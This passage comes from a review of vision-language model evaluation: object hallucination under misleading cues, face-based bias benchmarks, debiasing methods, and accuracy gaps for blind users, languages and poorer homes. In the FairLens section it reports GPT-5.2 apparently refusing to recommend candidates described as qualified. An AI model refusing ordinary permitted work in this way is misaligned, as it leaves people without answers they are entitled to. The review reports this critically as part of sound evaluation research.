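The predicted error in a new setting is

predicted error = source error + R × d,

where d is the share of questions on which the cue misleads. If there are several cues, each adds its own product of R and d. Source error is the model's error on 200 ordinary questions, half about present objects and half about unrelated absent ones. SRA picks the model with the lowest predicted error.

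Suppose a company is choosing between two models to check workshop photographs for missing equipment. In this invented example, model A has a source error of 4% and a reliance of 40 points, while model B has a source error of 10% and a reliance of 10 points.

| Questions on which the scene misleads (%) | Predicted error of A (%) | Predicted error of B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 10 | 8 | 11 |
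| 20 | 12 | 12 |
| 50 | 24 | 15 |
| 80 | 36 | 18 |

Model A is better if equipment is rarely missing, and model B is better once the scene is misleading for more than 20% of the questions. A leaderboard with a single score per model will therefore rank the two incorrectly on one side of that threshold, even with more data or better labels.

The company still has to estimate d. Mohammad and Younis count a question as misleading if the object is absent but at least two of the five objects most associated with it are present. A separate program flags questions that look misleading, and they correct its count for its known mistakes:

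d = (q − f) / (s − f).

Here q is the share of questions the program flags, s is the share of misleading questions it catches, and f is the share of other questions it flags by mistake. The program for COCO is weak, with an s of 37.7% and an f of 21.3%. If it flags 34.4% of the questions, the estimated share of misleading questions is (34.4 − 21.3) / (37.7 − 21.3), or 80%. One more flagged question in every hundred would raise the estimate by six points. On six new COCO test sets where the true share was 80%, the estimates ranged from 59% to 100%.

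### Does reliance predict failures?

Mohammad and Younis first checked whether the order of models changes between settings. They ranked 18 models by their error on questions about random objects, and then by how often the models hallucinated objects that the scene suggested. The correlation between the two rankings was −.15, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

With only 18 models, a moderate positive correlation is still possible. The rankings also measure somewhat different things, because the first counts missed objects as errors and the second counts only hallucinated ones. A model that answers "no" too often would do badly on the first and well on the second.

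The evidence for reliance is strongest for written words. Mohammad and Younis pasted the name of an absent object onto their source images and measured how often each model reported that object. That rate predicted how much the real notes in SCAM would mislead the models, with a correlation of .76 over 30 models and .93 over nine that were not used to design the method. The team fixed its predictions before those nine models answered any test question. But six of the nine share the same basic design, so they are not independent cases, and the 95% interval for their correlation runs from .58 to 1.

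Results for scenes are more mixed. On unedited COCO photographs, reliance correlated at .78 with the hallucination rates of the 18 models, and controlling for their general tendency to say "yes" hardly changed this. On DASH-B, the tendency to say "yes" was the better predictor. For the nine new models, it correlated at .98 with hallucination, compared with .80 for reliance, and reliance added nothing to the prediction after controlling for this tendency.

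### Choosing a model for new images

Mohammad and Younis tested whether the predictions help a developer choose a better model, using new photographs from COCO and two other large collections, Objects365 and OpenImages. In each test set, the scene was misleading for 80% of the questions. They registered the method and the expected results before they downloaded or selected any images. For each way of choosing among 21 candidate models, the table shows the error of the chosen model.

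| Way of choosing | Objects365 (%) | OpenImages (%) | COCO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 25.4 | 28.3 | 7.7 |
| Lowest source error | 29.3 | 31.5 | 6.6 |
| Highest average confidence on the new images | 24.6 | 26.9 | 5.3 |
| Lowest error on 400 labelled questions from the test sets | 17.5 | 20.0 | 5.3 |
| SRA | 17.6 | 19.9 | 6.4 |

On Objects365 and OpenImages together, SRA lowered the error of the chosen model from 30.4% to 18.8%. Choosing a model by source error was worse than choosing one at random. On COCO, SRA and source error performed almost equally, so the registered prediction of an improvement failed.

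The COCO questions were too easy for the cue to matter much. All 21 models correctly answered about 70% of the misleading questions in COCO, compared with 31% in OpenImages. SRA assumes that a misleading question does about as much harm in the new setting as on the edited source images. It predicted an average error of 35% on the new COCO images, but the actual figure was 7.7%. The score can therefore help rank models, but developers shouldn't read it as an error rate.

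SRA's success on the other two collections depends on a single choice between two models. In all eight of the misleading test sets from those collections, source error favoured InternVL3-14B and SRA favoured Qwen2.5-VL-7B. A developer could also have chosen Qwen2.5-VL-7B by picking the model with the fewest false "yes" answers on POPE's adversarial version.

That simpler rule did worse over a wider range of settings. Mohammad and Younis measured regret, the difference between the chosen model's error and that of the best candidate. Over 78 test sets, average regret was 4.4 points for the fixed POPE choice, 4.6 for source error and 2.2 for SRA. SRA has the advantage of switching models when misleading questions become common. When scene context was the only cue, switching to the POPE choice above a certain share of misleading questions did about as well, but the team picked that share after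 seeing the results.

Misleading questions are often rare. Of 492 human-written questions about whether COCO objects were present, only 6.7% were misleading by the study's definition. A developer who expects a similar mix of questions has little reason to look beyond ordinary accuracy.

SRA also failed to improve the choice of model on the SCAM photographs, although it predicted the effect of the notes well. It still selected InternVL3-14B, which had an error of 16.3%, over Qwen3-VL-8B, which had an error of 11.5%. The first term of the formula was misleading because the models' errors on visible objects in the source images had almost no relation to their errors on SCAM's clean copies.

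### CueDial: changing how often a cue misleads

Most benchmarks fix the share of misleading questions, so they can't show at what point a different model becomes the better choice. Mohammad and Younis built CueDial to vary that share from 0% to 50%. Each test set has 200 questions, and the right answer to half of them is "yes".

Suppose the cue is the scene, and 25% of the questions are about absent objects that the scene suggests. A test of 200 questions then has 100 about visible objects, 50 about absent objects that the scene suggests and 50 about unrelated absent objects. To raise the share to 50%, the experimenters replace the last 50 with more questions about absent objects that the scene suggests. The correct answer to half of the questions is still "no", so a model that always says "yes" gets half of them wrong at any share. A change in a model's error rate therefore can't come from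 a change in the balance of correct answers.

CueDial has eight groups of tests, four for scenes and four for text. The table gives each selection method's average regret with 30 candidate models, at the share where that method did worst. ATC (Average Thresholded Confidence) estimates accuracy from the fraction of answers above a confidence threshold. The nuclear norm ranks models higher when their predictions are both confident and varied. Both methods require running every candidate on the new images.

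| Cue and images | Source error (points) | SRA (points) | ATC (points) | Nuclear norm (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene, COCO | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Scene, LVIS (finer labels for COCO images) | 8.8 | 5.3 | 3.2 | 2.1 |
| Scene, OpenImages | 9.6 | 6.3 | 3.8 | 9.4 |
| Scene, Objects365 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 6.6 | 3.3 |
| Text denying an object, AMBER | 16.7 | 1.3 | 40.6 | 6.9 |
| Text denying an object, COCO | 25.9 | 2.7 | 43.5 | 5.3 |
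| Handwritten notes, SCAM | 4.6 | 4.6 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| Digital copies of the notes | 6.9 | 6.9 | 5.2 | 3.0 |

Confidence is a poor basis for choosing a model when text in the image denies that a visible object is there. Models misled by such text had an average confidence of 86%, not far below their 94% on clean images, and ATC chose models more than 40 points worse than the best one. SRA's choices were within three points of the best. However, these two groups favor SRA because their edits resemble the ones used to measure reliance.

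The nuclear norm did better than SRA in five of the eight groups. In the four scene groups, SRA also had the advantage of being given the true share of misleading questions instead of having to estimate it. SRA's main practical benefit over the nuclear norm is that it doesn't require running the candidate models on the new images.

Mohammad and Younis also checked the labels by having Claude Opus 5.5, which was not a candidate, examine questions on which at least 27 of the 30 models disagreed with the official answer. They then removed 835 of about 33,500 questions. A human reviewer checked a sample and agreed with Claude on 24 of the 27 flagged label errors that the reviewer could judge.

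### What a developer needs to use the method

SRA needs labels from the new image collection, because developers must first measure the error rates of the program that estimates d. This took 650 labelled questions each for Objects365 and OpenImages, and 1,200 for COCO. With that many labels, a developer could test the candidate models directly. When Mohammad and Younis drew 650 labelled questions from the test sets, choosing the model with the lowest error on those questions matched SRA on OpenImages and came within 0.4 points of it on Objects365. On COCO, this method beat SRA with 100 labelled questions.

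SRA also saves little computing time in a single setting. Most of the models took between 11 and 107 minutes to answer 6,400 questions, so 650 would take about one to 11 minutes. The method makes more sense for a developer who expects many settings within one image collection, with different shares of misleading questions, because the same labels can be reused for all of them.

The developer also has to know which cues to look for and define them narrowly. A model's reliance on text that denies a visible object did not predict whether the SCAM notes would mislead it. The correlation was −.50, so models that resisted one kind of text tended to be more vulnerable to the other.

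All 40 models in the study were open and fit on a single 16-gigabyte graphics card. Larger commercial models may behave differently, but the measurement doesn't require access to their internal probabilities, because using only the "yes" and "no" answers gave almost the same ranking.

A more serious limit is that the main tests cover only yes/no questions about whether an object is present, not counts, colours, or what happens when a model repeats a hallucinated object later in a conversation. In a separate test, the models named the objects in the SCAM photographs in their own words. Reliance measured with yes/no questions did not correlate with reliance in this test (−.02). Reliance measured with free answers predicted the damage from the notes, with a correlation of .74 over all 40 models, so a developer has to measure reliance in the form of answer that users will receive.

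## FairLens: judgments about people from their faces

Many questions about people cannot be answered from a photograph of their face, such as whether they are qualified for a job or have committed a crime. A VLM that answers anyway may rely on stereotypes from its training data. FairLens, a benchmark from September 2026, tests eight VLMs on such questions. Its results show that a model can treat two groups almost identically and still judge both without evidence.

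### Stereotypes in VQA datasets

Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Gender and Racial Bias in Visual Question Answering Datasets*, examined five datasets, including VQA v2, GQA and Visual Genome. They sorted questions by gendered words such as "he" and "woman", and found about twice as many questions about men as about women. In VQA v2, "skateboarding" is the answer to 835 questions about men and 60 about women. As a share of the questions about each gender, it is nearly seven times as common for men. "Blonde" is about four times as common for women.

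Some answers have no basis in the image. Asked what two women in a photograph were talking about, annotators wrote "men", "hair" and "shopping". For a question about why a woman is surfing, the recorded answer is "to burn off calories". In Visual Genome, an annotator answered "White" to a question about race when the image showed only fingertips. Hirota and colleagues found such examples mostly where the question couldn't be answered from the image. They found no gender-stereotyped examples among more than 300 samples each from GQA, whose questions were generated by a program, and Visual7W, whose makers had removed questions that couldn't be answered from the image.

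The study argues that a model relying on language priors, and so calling every banana yellow, should repeat a stereotype about women just as readily. It does not prove this, because it analysed datasets and trained no models. But it cites earlier work by Manjunatha and colleagues, who found that a model gave more varied answers to "What is he doing?" (such as skateboarding and surfing) than to "What is she doing?" (texting).

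Skewed answers also don't necessarily lead to stereotyping. A model that answers "skateboarding" because it detects a skateboard is right whoever is riding it. The argument is more convincing for questions like the one about the women's conversation, where better vision would not help and a model can only guess or decline.

### The questions and the four measures

For *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) used 1,505 photographs of adults from UTKFace, a collection of cropped face images labelled by age, gender and race. They asked each model 69 questions about every photograph, covering hiring, law and health. Of these questions, 38 were multiple-choice and 31 asked for free text.

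Some of the multiple-choice questions include the evidence needed to answer them. For example, one describes a candidate as qualified and experienced and asks whether to invite them to an interview. The right answer is "yes", whatever the person looks like. Others ask whether the person is a police officer or a suspect, or a doctor or a nurse. For 21 of the 38 questions, the right answer is "cannot tell".

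Soundness is the share of multiple-choice answers that are right by this standard. The demographic parity gap concerns adverse answers, which would put the person at a disadvantage, such as "suspect" or a refusal to interview a qualified candidate. If r_g is the share of adverse answers for group g, the gap is

parity gap = highest r_g − lowest r_g.

The association rate is the share of answers other than "cannot tell" to 14 questions about roles, health and criminality that no one can answer from a face. The association gap is the difference between the highest and lowest association rates among the groups.

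Suppose a model answers two questions about each of 100 women and 100 men. The first describes the person as a qualified candidate, and the second asks whether they are a police officer or a suspect.

| Answer | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Invite the qualified candidate | 98 | 96 |
| Do not invite the qualified candidate | 2 | 4 |
| Police officer | 80 | 50 |
| Suspect | 10 | 40 |
| Cannot tell | 10 | 10 |

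The model gives 214 right answers out of 400 (98 + 96 + 10 + 10), so its soundness is 53.5%. Its adverse rate is 6% for women (12 of 200) and 22% for men (44 of 200), a parity gap of 16 points. The association rate, which measures how often the model gives any label, is 90% for both groups. The association gap is therefore zero, even though the model labels men as suspects four times as often.

In this example, the difference shows up in the parity gap. But on six of the questions about roles, including "doctor or nurse", no answer counts as adverse. Calling every man a doctor and every woman a nurse would lower a model's soundness but wouldn't affect either gap.

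### Equal rates can hide bad answers

The table gives averages over the three domains. In the last column, a language model judged whether free-text answers were biased.

| Model | Soundness (%) | Parity gap (points) | Association rate (%) | Association gap (points) | Biased free text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 93.8 | 0.4 | 5.4 | 7.1 | 12.2 |
| InternVL3 | 88.1 | 0.3 | 7.8 | 2.8 | 10.0 |
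| Qwen2.5-VL | 85.7 | 2.0 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.1 | 0.2 | 6.9 | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-VL | 65.8 | 1.2 | 31.9 | 8.1 | 11.2 |
| CogVLM | 62.3 | 2.1 | 30.6 | 2.7 | 21.9 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 35.0 | 4.0 | 82.2 | 9.3 | 19.5 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 21.9 | 6.2 | 99.0 | 0.7 | 14.6 |

Llama-3.2-Vision gave an unsupported label 99.0% of the time, yet it had the smallest association gap, 0.7 points. When nearly everyone gets a label, the rates for different groups can't differ much, so a small gap doesn't make a model suitable for use at, for example, a security checkpoint. Llama also had the largest parity gap of the eight models.

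GPT-5.2 has the smallest parity gap, 0.2 points, but a soundness of only 77.1%. Its failures seem to be of a different kind, since it rarely gave unsupported labels. Its soundness was lowest in hiring (67.4%), where 15 of the 21 questions supply the evidence, so many of its errors there probably came from not following that evidence. For example, it may have refused to recommend candidates whom the question described as qualified. Khazaie and colleagues would count such a refusal as wrong if it matched none of the answer options. If GPT-5.2 did this for every group, the parity gap would stay small.

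A program that always answered "cannot tell" would get a soundness score of 68%, higher than four of the eight models scored. One that never gave that answer but got every answerable question right would score 32%. Llama scored only 21.9%, so it must also have failed on some questions that it had enough information to answer.

The free-text scores don't follow soundness closely. InternVL3 has a soundness of 88.1%, but the judge flagged 10.0% of its free-text answers. Some questions invite such answers, for instance by asking what a security officer might incorrectly worry about, so the judge may flag a model for doing what it was asked.

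### Small gaps and large ratios

A gap of one percentage point sounds harmless, but it can mean that one group gets several times as many adverse answers as another.

| Model and domain | Lower adverse rate (%) | Higher adverse rate (%) | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3, health | 0.1 (Asian) | 0.9 (Black) | 0.8 | 9.0 |
| Qwen3-VL, hiring | 0.3 (women) | 1.4 (men) | 1.1 | 4.8 |
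| Qwen2.5-VL, hiring | 0.8 (women) | 3.5 (men) | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision, health | 46.2 (women) | 58.0 (men) | 11.8 | 1.3 |

The gap measures the additional harm to the worse-off group. Out of 10,000 answers about each gender, Qwen3-VL would give about 110 more adverse answers about men than about women, and Llama about 1,180 more. The ratio shows how unevenly the harm falls, and by that measure Qwen3-VL is worse than Llama.

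Ratios are unreliable when the lower rate is close to zero. InternVL3's 0.1% adverse rate for Asian people in health is about one answer out of 1,026 (six questions about each of 171 photographs). One more adverse answer would roughly halve the ratio of 9. Khazaie and colleagues give no confidence intervals. The hiring ratios are more reliable because they use 17 questions and hundreds of photographs of each gender.

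### Changing only the face

Photographs of different people differ in more than gender or race. The men in a collection may be older than the women, look sterner, or be photographed in worse light. FairLens can therefore show that a model treats two groups of photographs differently, but not that gender or race is the reason. Its soundness scores avoid this problem, because the right answer is the same for every face.

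In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the effect of the face. They took 48 real photographs of people in six occupations and had an image generator edit each face into ten versions, covering five racial groups and two genders. The clothes, pose and background were meant to stay the same. They tested five VLMs on the resulting 480 images, called FOCUS.

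In one test, models chose which of two versions of a person looked likely to earn more. They tended to choose men, but when asked whom they would feel more comfortable approaching for directions, they tended to choose women. In 79% of the pairings between groups, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same group as the likely higher earner more than nine times out of ten. However, the prompt told models to imitate how people in society judge others, even if those judgments are stereotypes. A model that knows the stereotypes but doesn't use them elsewhere could give the same answers.

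In a second test, models had to choose a person's salary bracket from appearance alone, and they tended to place men in higher brackets. The test had no option to decline, so every answer it allowed would be unsound by the FairLens standard.

In the third test, the closest to a real decision, models received a portrait and a short biography and recommended a salary. With the six occupations combined, Chen and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of race or gender for GPT-5 or Gemini. Combining occupations can hide gaps that point in opposite directions, but the evidence of bias in these two models is much weaker here than in the income comparisons. For Llama-3.2-90B, the effect of race was significant in every occupation.

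Controlling the background seems to affect Gemini's judgments. Chen and colleagues compared its salary brackets on FOCUS with those on VisBias, an older benchmark of ordinary photographs. They measured how far each group's answers differed from the overall pattern. On FOCUS, the difference was about 80% smaller for Black people and 59% smaller for men. For education, however, the difference for Black people was twice as large on FOCUS. The two collections also show different people, so background control may not explain all of these changes.

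Chen and colleagues acknowledge that some edits to the race and gender of a face also changed the hair, the collar, a few background pixels or the person's apparent age. In 12.1% of the images, the expression differed from the usual one for that photograph. A face edited to look female may sit on a body that still looks male. When they kept only the images in which face and body matched, the gender gap in salary brackets was still 87% as large as with all the images.

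A check with a second image generator, using two photographs per occupation, found differences between groups of a similar overall size. But for Gemini and Qwen, the salary gap favoured the same gender with both generators in only half of the occupations. Claims about which group a model favours in a particular occupation therefore need more photographs.

### When the image does not show a person's gender

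The wording of a question can also determine whether a bias shows. For *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) generated 60 pictures for each of 15 occupations, showing faceless or obscured people at work. When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the four models tested almost never mentioned a gender. The fourth, LLaVA, sometimes did, and called 80% of the delivery drivers men.

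They then asked the models to guess "male" or "female" in one word.

| Occupation | Women in the US workforce (%) | "Male" answers, lowest to highest model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5.1 | 100 |
| Scientist | 49.4 | 88–98 |
| Nurse | 87.3 | 33–58 |
| Hairdresser | 92.0 | 88–97 |
| Babysitter | 93.2 | 72–97 |
| Preschool teacher | 97.1 | 40–73 |
| Makeup artist | 98.0 | 12–40 |

These guesses seem to reflect both occupational stereotypes and a general tendency to label an unknown person as male. Stereotypes alone can't explain the guesses, because they would lead a model to label most hairdressers and babysitters as women.

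Marin-Llobet and colleagues looked for the source of this tendency inside the models. They compared the internal representation of each part of an image with those of words such as "father" and "woman". For hairdressers, florists and preschool teachers, the representations were closer to female words in the middle layers, but this association collapsed near the output. When the models received only the name of an occupation, the female association of nurses, florists and librarians instead grew stronger towards the output. Similarity between representations need not affect the answer, but in a further experiment, removing a gender-related component from the middle layers made "female" answers less common.

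The figures may not be completely ambiguous. An image generator drew them and one person checked them, so some may have had slightly masculine builds. The team got similar results with real photographs of construction workers and nurses, but did not test real photographs of hairdressers or babysitters.

### Gendered examples in the prompt

Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, tested whether the gender of the people in a prompt's worked examples matters. They gave six VLMs up to eight examples showing only men, only women or a mixture.

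When models had to choose between "his" and "her" for a person in a picture, examples of one gender led to more errors about the other. MiniCPM's error rate was originally 27.5 points lower for men than for women. After eight examples with women, it was 27.2 points higher for men. Image captions shifted in the same direction, but usually by only a point or two.

The effect did not appear in VQA. Across the different sets of examples, the gap between a model's accuracy on pictures of men and of women varied by at most 1.8 points. Xiang and colleagues conclude that gendered examples matter only when the answer itself contains gendered words. But they tested only three models on VQA, and measured accuracy on questions answerable from the image. Gendered examples might still change whether a model calls someone a doctor or a nurse.

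Choosing examples that resemble the new image did not reduce the bias in captions, partly because the examples came from a collection with twice as many men as women. Replacing the photographs in the examples with generated images reduced the difference in error rates by less than a point for three of four models, and most models also mentioned gender less often.

### Correcting bias while the model answers

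Developers can reduce social bias by retraining a model, but several recent methods work only while the model is producing an answer. *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes CED, which combines the answers a model would give for different groups.

Suppose the image shows a woman in an office. CED first finds a direction in the model's image features that separates pictures of women from pictures of men. It shifts the features along this direction to imitate a man in the same scene, without editing the picture itself. It then finds the layer of the language model at which the two versions lead to the most different predictions, and combines them there:

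combined scores = w · z + ŵ · ẑ.

Here z and ẑ are the scores for the next word from the original and shifted features. The weights w and ŵ favour the more certain prediction for each word. They seem to matter little, because increasing the method's sensitivity to certainty sixteen-fold changed the measured bias only from 7.86% to 7.99%. The choice of layer matters more, since combining the predictions at the last layer instead left a bias of 11.09%.

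The next table gives results on GenderBias-VL, where a model chooses between two occupations for the person shown. Bias is how much the probability of choosing an occupation changes when the person's gender changes. The comparison method prompts the model to explain possible biases before it answers.

| Model | Original bias (%) | Bias with explanation (%) | Bias with CED (%) | Original accuracy (%) | Accuracy with explanation (%) | Accuracy with CED (%) |
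|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 23.2 | 13.6 | 7.9 | 68.5 | 62.1 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-VL | 15.7 | 7.4 | 4.1 | 77.7 | 69.9 | 76.0 |
| InternVL2 | 16.2 | 14.2 | 9.1 | 76.1 | 75.7 | 78.8 |

CED reduces bias more than asking for an explanation does, and it lowers accuracy less. It can still make a particular answer worse. For one picture of a legal secretary, the original model gave the correct occupation a probability of 94%, compared with 77% for a copy of the picture showing the other gender. With CED, the probabilities were 76% and 82%. The gap shrank from 16 points to seven, mainly because the model became less sure of a correct answer.

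CED also slows models down. LLaVA-1.5 took 7.80 seconds instead of 5.49 to write 128 tokens, which is 42% longer. On MMBench, a general test, Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell from 83.9% to 81.7%, while the other two models lost less than half a point. CED also needs access to a model's internal features, so people who use a commercial model through its public interface cannot apply it. Xiao and colleagues tested CED only for gender and race.

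*GGSS* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) aims to limit such side effects by correcting only part of the image. Most of an image's visual tokens describe features such as the background or pose, and correcting every token equally can damage this information. GGSS uses the FOCUS images to estimate how race or gender changes the tokens, then makes larger corrections to those with a stronger demographic signal. It achieved the lowest average bias on all four models tested, with a statistically significant reduction on three, and changed accuracy on the general benchmark MMStar by at most 0.6 points. GGSS learned from some occupations in FOCUS and was tested on another, but the same image generator edited all the images, so GGSS may have partly learned to remove traces of the editing.

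Retraining may still be better where it is possible. *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness* (2026) adjusts individual internal features linked to gender, age or race, but it cites an earlier comparison in which LoRA fine-tuning gave the best balance between reducing bias and preserving general performance.

Making a model's answers more equal across groups does not make them justified. In ModSCAN, another benchmark that Xiao and colleagues used, models choose which face goes with a word. For "terrorist", LLaVA-1.5 without CED chose a Black person's face 39% of the time and a White person's 12%. With CED, these shares were 29% and 25%, close to an even split among the four racial groups in the test. The model still chose a face every time, because the test did not let it decline. Training a model to decline addresses this problem more directly, although a model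 that declines too readily will also fail to answer when the question supplies the evidence.

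## Accuracy across countries, incomes, languages and blind users

A VLM that treats everyone in its pictures alike can still be less accurate for some of the people who use it. Suppose an app answers 90% of questions correctly for nine tenths of its users and 60% for the rest. Its average accuracy is

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87%.

If the app spreads until the two groups are equal in size, average accuracy falls to 75%, even though the model and its accuracy for each group stay the same. The 12-point drop equals the gap between the groups (30 points) times the increase in the second group's share (0.4).

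The average also gives a developer little reason to fix the problem while the second group is still small. If that group makes up a tenth of users, raising its accuracy by nine points improves the average only as much as raising the first group's accuracy by one point.

### Photographs taken by blind people

VizWiz, one of the distant test sets for PaliGemma, began as an app through which employees or volunteers answered blind people's questions about their photographs. *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018) turned these requests into the first VQA dataset whose questions come from people who wanted to know the answers. More than a quarter of the questions are unanswerable, and the photographers often couldn't know this because they couldn't see their photographs.

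Low scores on VizWiz have at least two causes, because both the photographs and the questions differ from those in other datasets. A similar collection of everyday questions from sighted people would help to separate the two, but *Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (2021) reported finding none.

Garg, Morgan and colleagues (2025), in *It's trained by non-disabled people*, examined how faults in photographs affect accuracy. They labelled the faults in 1,859 VizWiz pictures of household products and had four VLMs caption the pictures. This tests captioning instead of VQA, but a caption that names the product also answers the question "What is this?" The best model, GPT-4.1, was right for 98% of the pictures without faults, 75% of those with faults such as blur, bad framing or rotation, and 69% of those with several faults.

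Some products, such as cans with curved labels, are also harder to identify. In a statistical analysis that included the faults and the content, both lowered accuracy.

Image quality alone can therefore produce a gap between groups. If 10% of sighted people's photographs and 50% of blind people's had a fault, GPT-4.1 would be right about 96% of the time for sighted people and 87% for blind people, even though it handles any given photograph the same way, whoever took it.

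Garg and colleagues also surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people who use AI tools to describe images. About two thirds would most often choose AI over human help to read a food label or identify an unknown item at home. More than half said they use only AI when privacy matters most, so nobody else is likely to catch a mistake in those cases.

The most detailed evidence on assistive products comes from a diary study, *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026). In late 2024, 20 blind and low-vision people spent two weeks using an app the researchers had modelled on Seeing AI, Microsoft's app for blind people. GPT-4o described each photograph in one sentence, and the user could then ask questions about it.

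The descriptions contained no invented details in 91.8% of the 551 cases. The answers were much less reliable. About 22% contained false information, and the app declined to answer another 11% of the questions. For questions about text or graphics, 34.6% of the answers contained false information. Many of these errors were hard to notice, such as a wrong address or a confusion between doses of 100 and 200 milligrams.

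The app was also inconsistent about private information. It refused to read out names and addresses for some participants, but read out salaries and full names on medical labels for others.

Participants still trusted the app. Only 26 of their 446 trust ratings were in the lowest two of five categories, and low ratings typically followed mistakes that the participants had noticed. Blind people often can't check an answer against the label on the bottle as a sighted person can, so they would be at greater risk even if the answers were equally accurate for both groups. A wrong dose is also worse for them than a refusal, because after a refusal they know to take another picture.

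The study has limits. All participants were experienced users of such apps, and the researchers told them not to base critical decisions on the answers alone. The short descriptions were meant to encourage questions, so users of an app with longer descriptions might ask fewer. Newer models may also make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o did in 2024.

### Countries and languages

Most multilingual VQA datasets consist of translated questions about the same, mostly Western pictures. For *CVQA*, Romero, Lyu and colleagues (2024) instead asked people who knew each place to choose pictures of its food, buildings, traditions and daily life, using their own photographs where possible. These contributors wrote each question in the local language and in English, with one right answer and three plausible wrong ones, and a second person from the same group checked it. The dataset has 10,374 questions from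 30 countries in 31 languages, divided into 39 country-language pairs. Indonesia, for example, has separate sets in Indonesian and Javanese.

| Model and questions | Asked in English (%) | Asked in the local language (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, all countries | 75.4 | 74.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, all countries | 66.9 | 68.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, all countries | 49.6 | 35.5 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Brazil | 60.7 | 51.2 |
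| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Mongolia | 40.0 | 27.6 |

LLaVA's accuracy falls by 9.5 points for Brazil when the questions are in Portuguese instead of English, and by 12.4 points for Mongolia when they are in Mongolian. Random guessing would score 25%. LLaVA keeps almost three quarters of its English advantage over guessing in Portuguese, but less than a fifth in Mongolian, where the remaining 2.6 points could be due to chance.

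LLaVA is 21 points less accurate on the Mongolian questions than on the Brazilian ones even when both are in English, so language isn't the whole problem. Romero and colleagues warn that comparisons between countries may be unfair, because contributors in some places mostly asked what something is, while others asked questions that require deeper knowledge. The lower accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the model knows less about Mongolia.

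Seeing the answer options as a list also raises scores. When LLaVA had to rate each of the four possible answers without seeing the list, its average in English fell from 49.6% to 30%. A person who asks about a dish in a photograph doesn't supply four possible names, so scores obtained with the list probably overstate how useful the model would be.

Countries that share a language can differ too. *JEEM* (Kadaoui, Atwany and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,178 pictures from Jordan, the United Arab Emirates, Egypt and Morocco, with 10,890 questions in the four local dialects of Arabic. One person described a picture, a second wrote five questions after reading only the description, and the questions were answered from the picture. This imitates a blind person talking to an assistant and keeps people from asking only about what they can see.

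GPT-4o did better than five VLMs built to handle Arabic. The table shows its scores on a scale of 1 to 5. The judge rated "accuracy" by whether the text matched the picture, and "dialect" by whether the text sounded like the local dialect.

| Country | Answers: accuracy, GPT-4 as judge | Answers: dialect, GPT-4 as judge | Descriptions: accuracy, GPT-4 as judge | Descriptions: accuracy, human judges |
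|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 3.56 | 4.26 | 3.84 | 4.84 |
| Emirates | 3.64 | 3.87 | 3.58 | 3.24 |
| Egypt | 3.26 | 4.54 | 3.16 | 4.44 |
| Morocco | 3.52 | 4.56 | 3.48 | 4.64 |

In the first column, answers are most accurate for the Emirates and least accurate for Egypt, but the last two columns give reason to doubt this ranking. For descriptions of the same pictures, the automatic judge also put Egypt last, while people put the Emirates last by more than a point. Relying on an automatic judge can therefore hide the group for which a model does worst. No people rated the answers to questions, so JEEM can't be used to tell which country gets the worst ones.

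Recent models are still often wrong on questions about local culture. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) tested 16 VLMs on handwritten questions that combine pictures with knowledge of Polish culture, and the best, Qwen3.5-397B, scored 71.45%. Tests that removed the image or the question showed that the models needed both to do well.

### Rich and poor homes

The main evidence on poverty comes from Dollar Street, a collection of 38,479 household photographs from 63 countries. Each photograph is labelled with a topic, such as "stove", and the household's monthly income, which ranges from about $27 to $19,671 after adjustment for local prices. The results below are for matching and labelling images, not VQA. A model that can't recognise a stove will probably also fail on questions about it, but the gap between rich and poor households could be smaller in VQA, because a question like "Is the stove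 lit?" already names the object.

*Culture Affordance Atlas* (Nwatu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. For a topic with N photographs, it selected the N photographs in the whole collection that CLIP scored highest for that topic. This missed more of the photographs from poorer homes than from richer ones.

Better models don't necessarily close such gaps. *STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) tested 27 image classifiers on 1,600 Dollar Street photographs and ranked them by a score meant to predict accuracy on unfamiliar data. The score is high when a model gives similar outputs for pictures of the same kind of object and different outputs for pictures of different kinds. Models with higher scores did better for all income groups, but the improvement was larger, in percentage points, for higher-income homes.

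Mahbub and Biswas describe the gains as proportional. Suppose a better model raised accuracy by a tenth in both groups, from 80% to 88% for richer homes and from 40% to 44% for poorer ones. Average accuracy would rise, but the gap would grow from 40 points to 44, and errors would fall by 40% for richer homes and only 7% for poorer ones. The real gap may be larger than the one measured in this sample, which leaves out the poorest homes because its incomes start at $210 a month.

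### Five possible causes and how to test them

A low score for a region or income group doesn't reveal what to fix. Each of five possible causes calls for a different experiment.

| Possible cause | What to keep the same | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Few training images | Model design, amount of training data and test | Share of training images from the region |
| Unfamiliar objects | Room, lighting and question | The object, such as a clay stove or a gas cooker |
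| Names that don't fit | Model and images | The label |
| Translation | Image and meaning of the question | The language |
| One culture's standard | The model's answers | The people who judge them |

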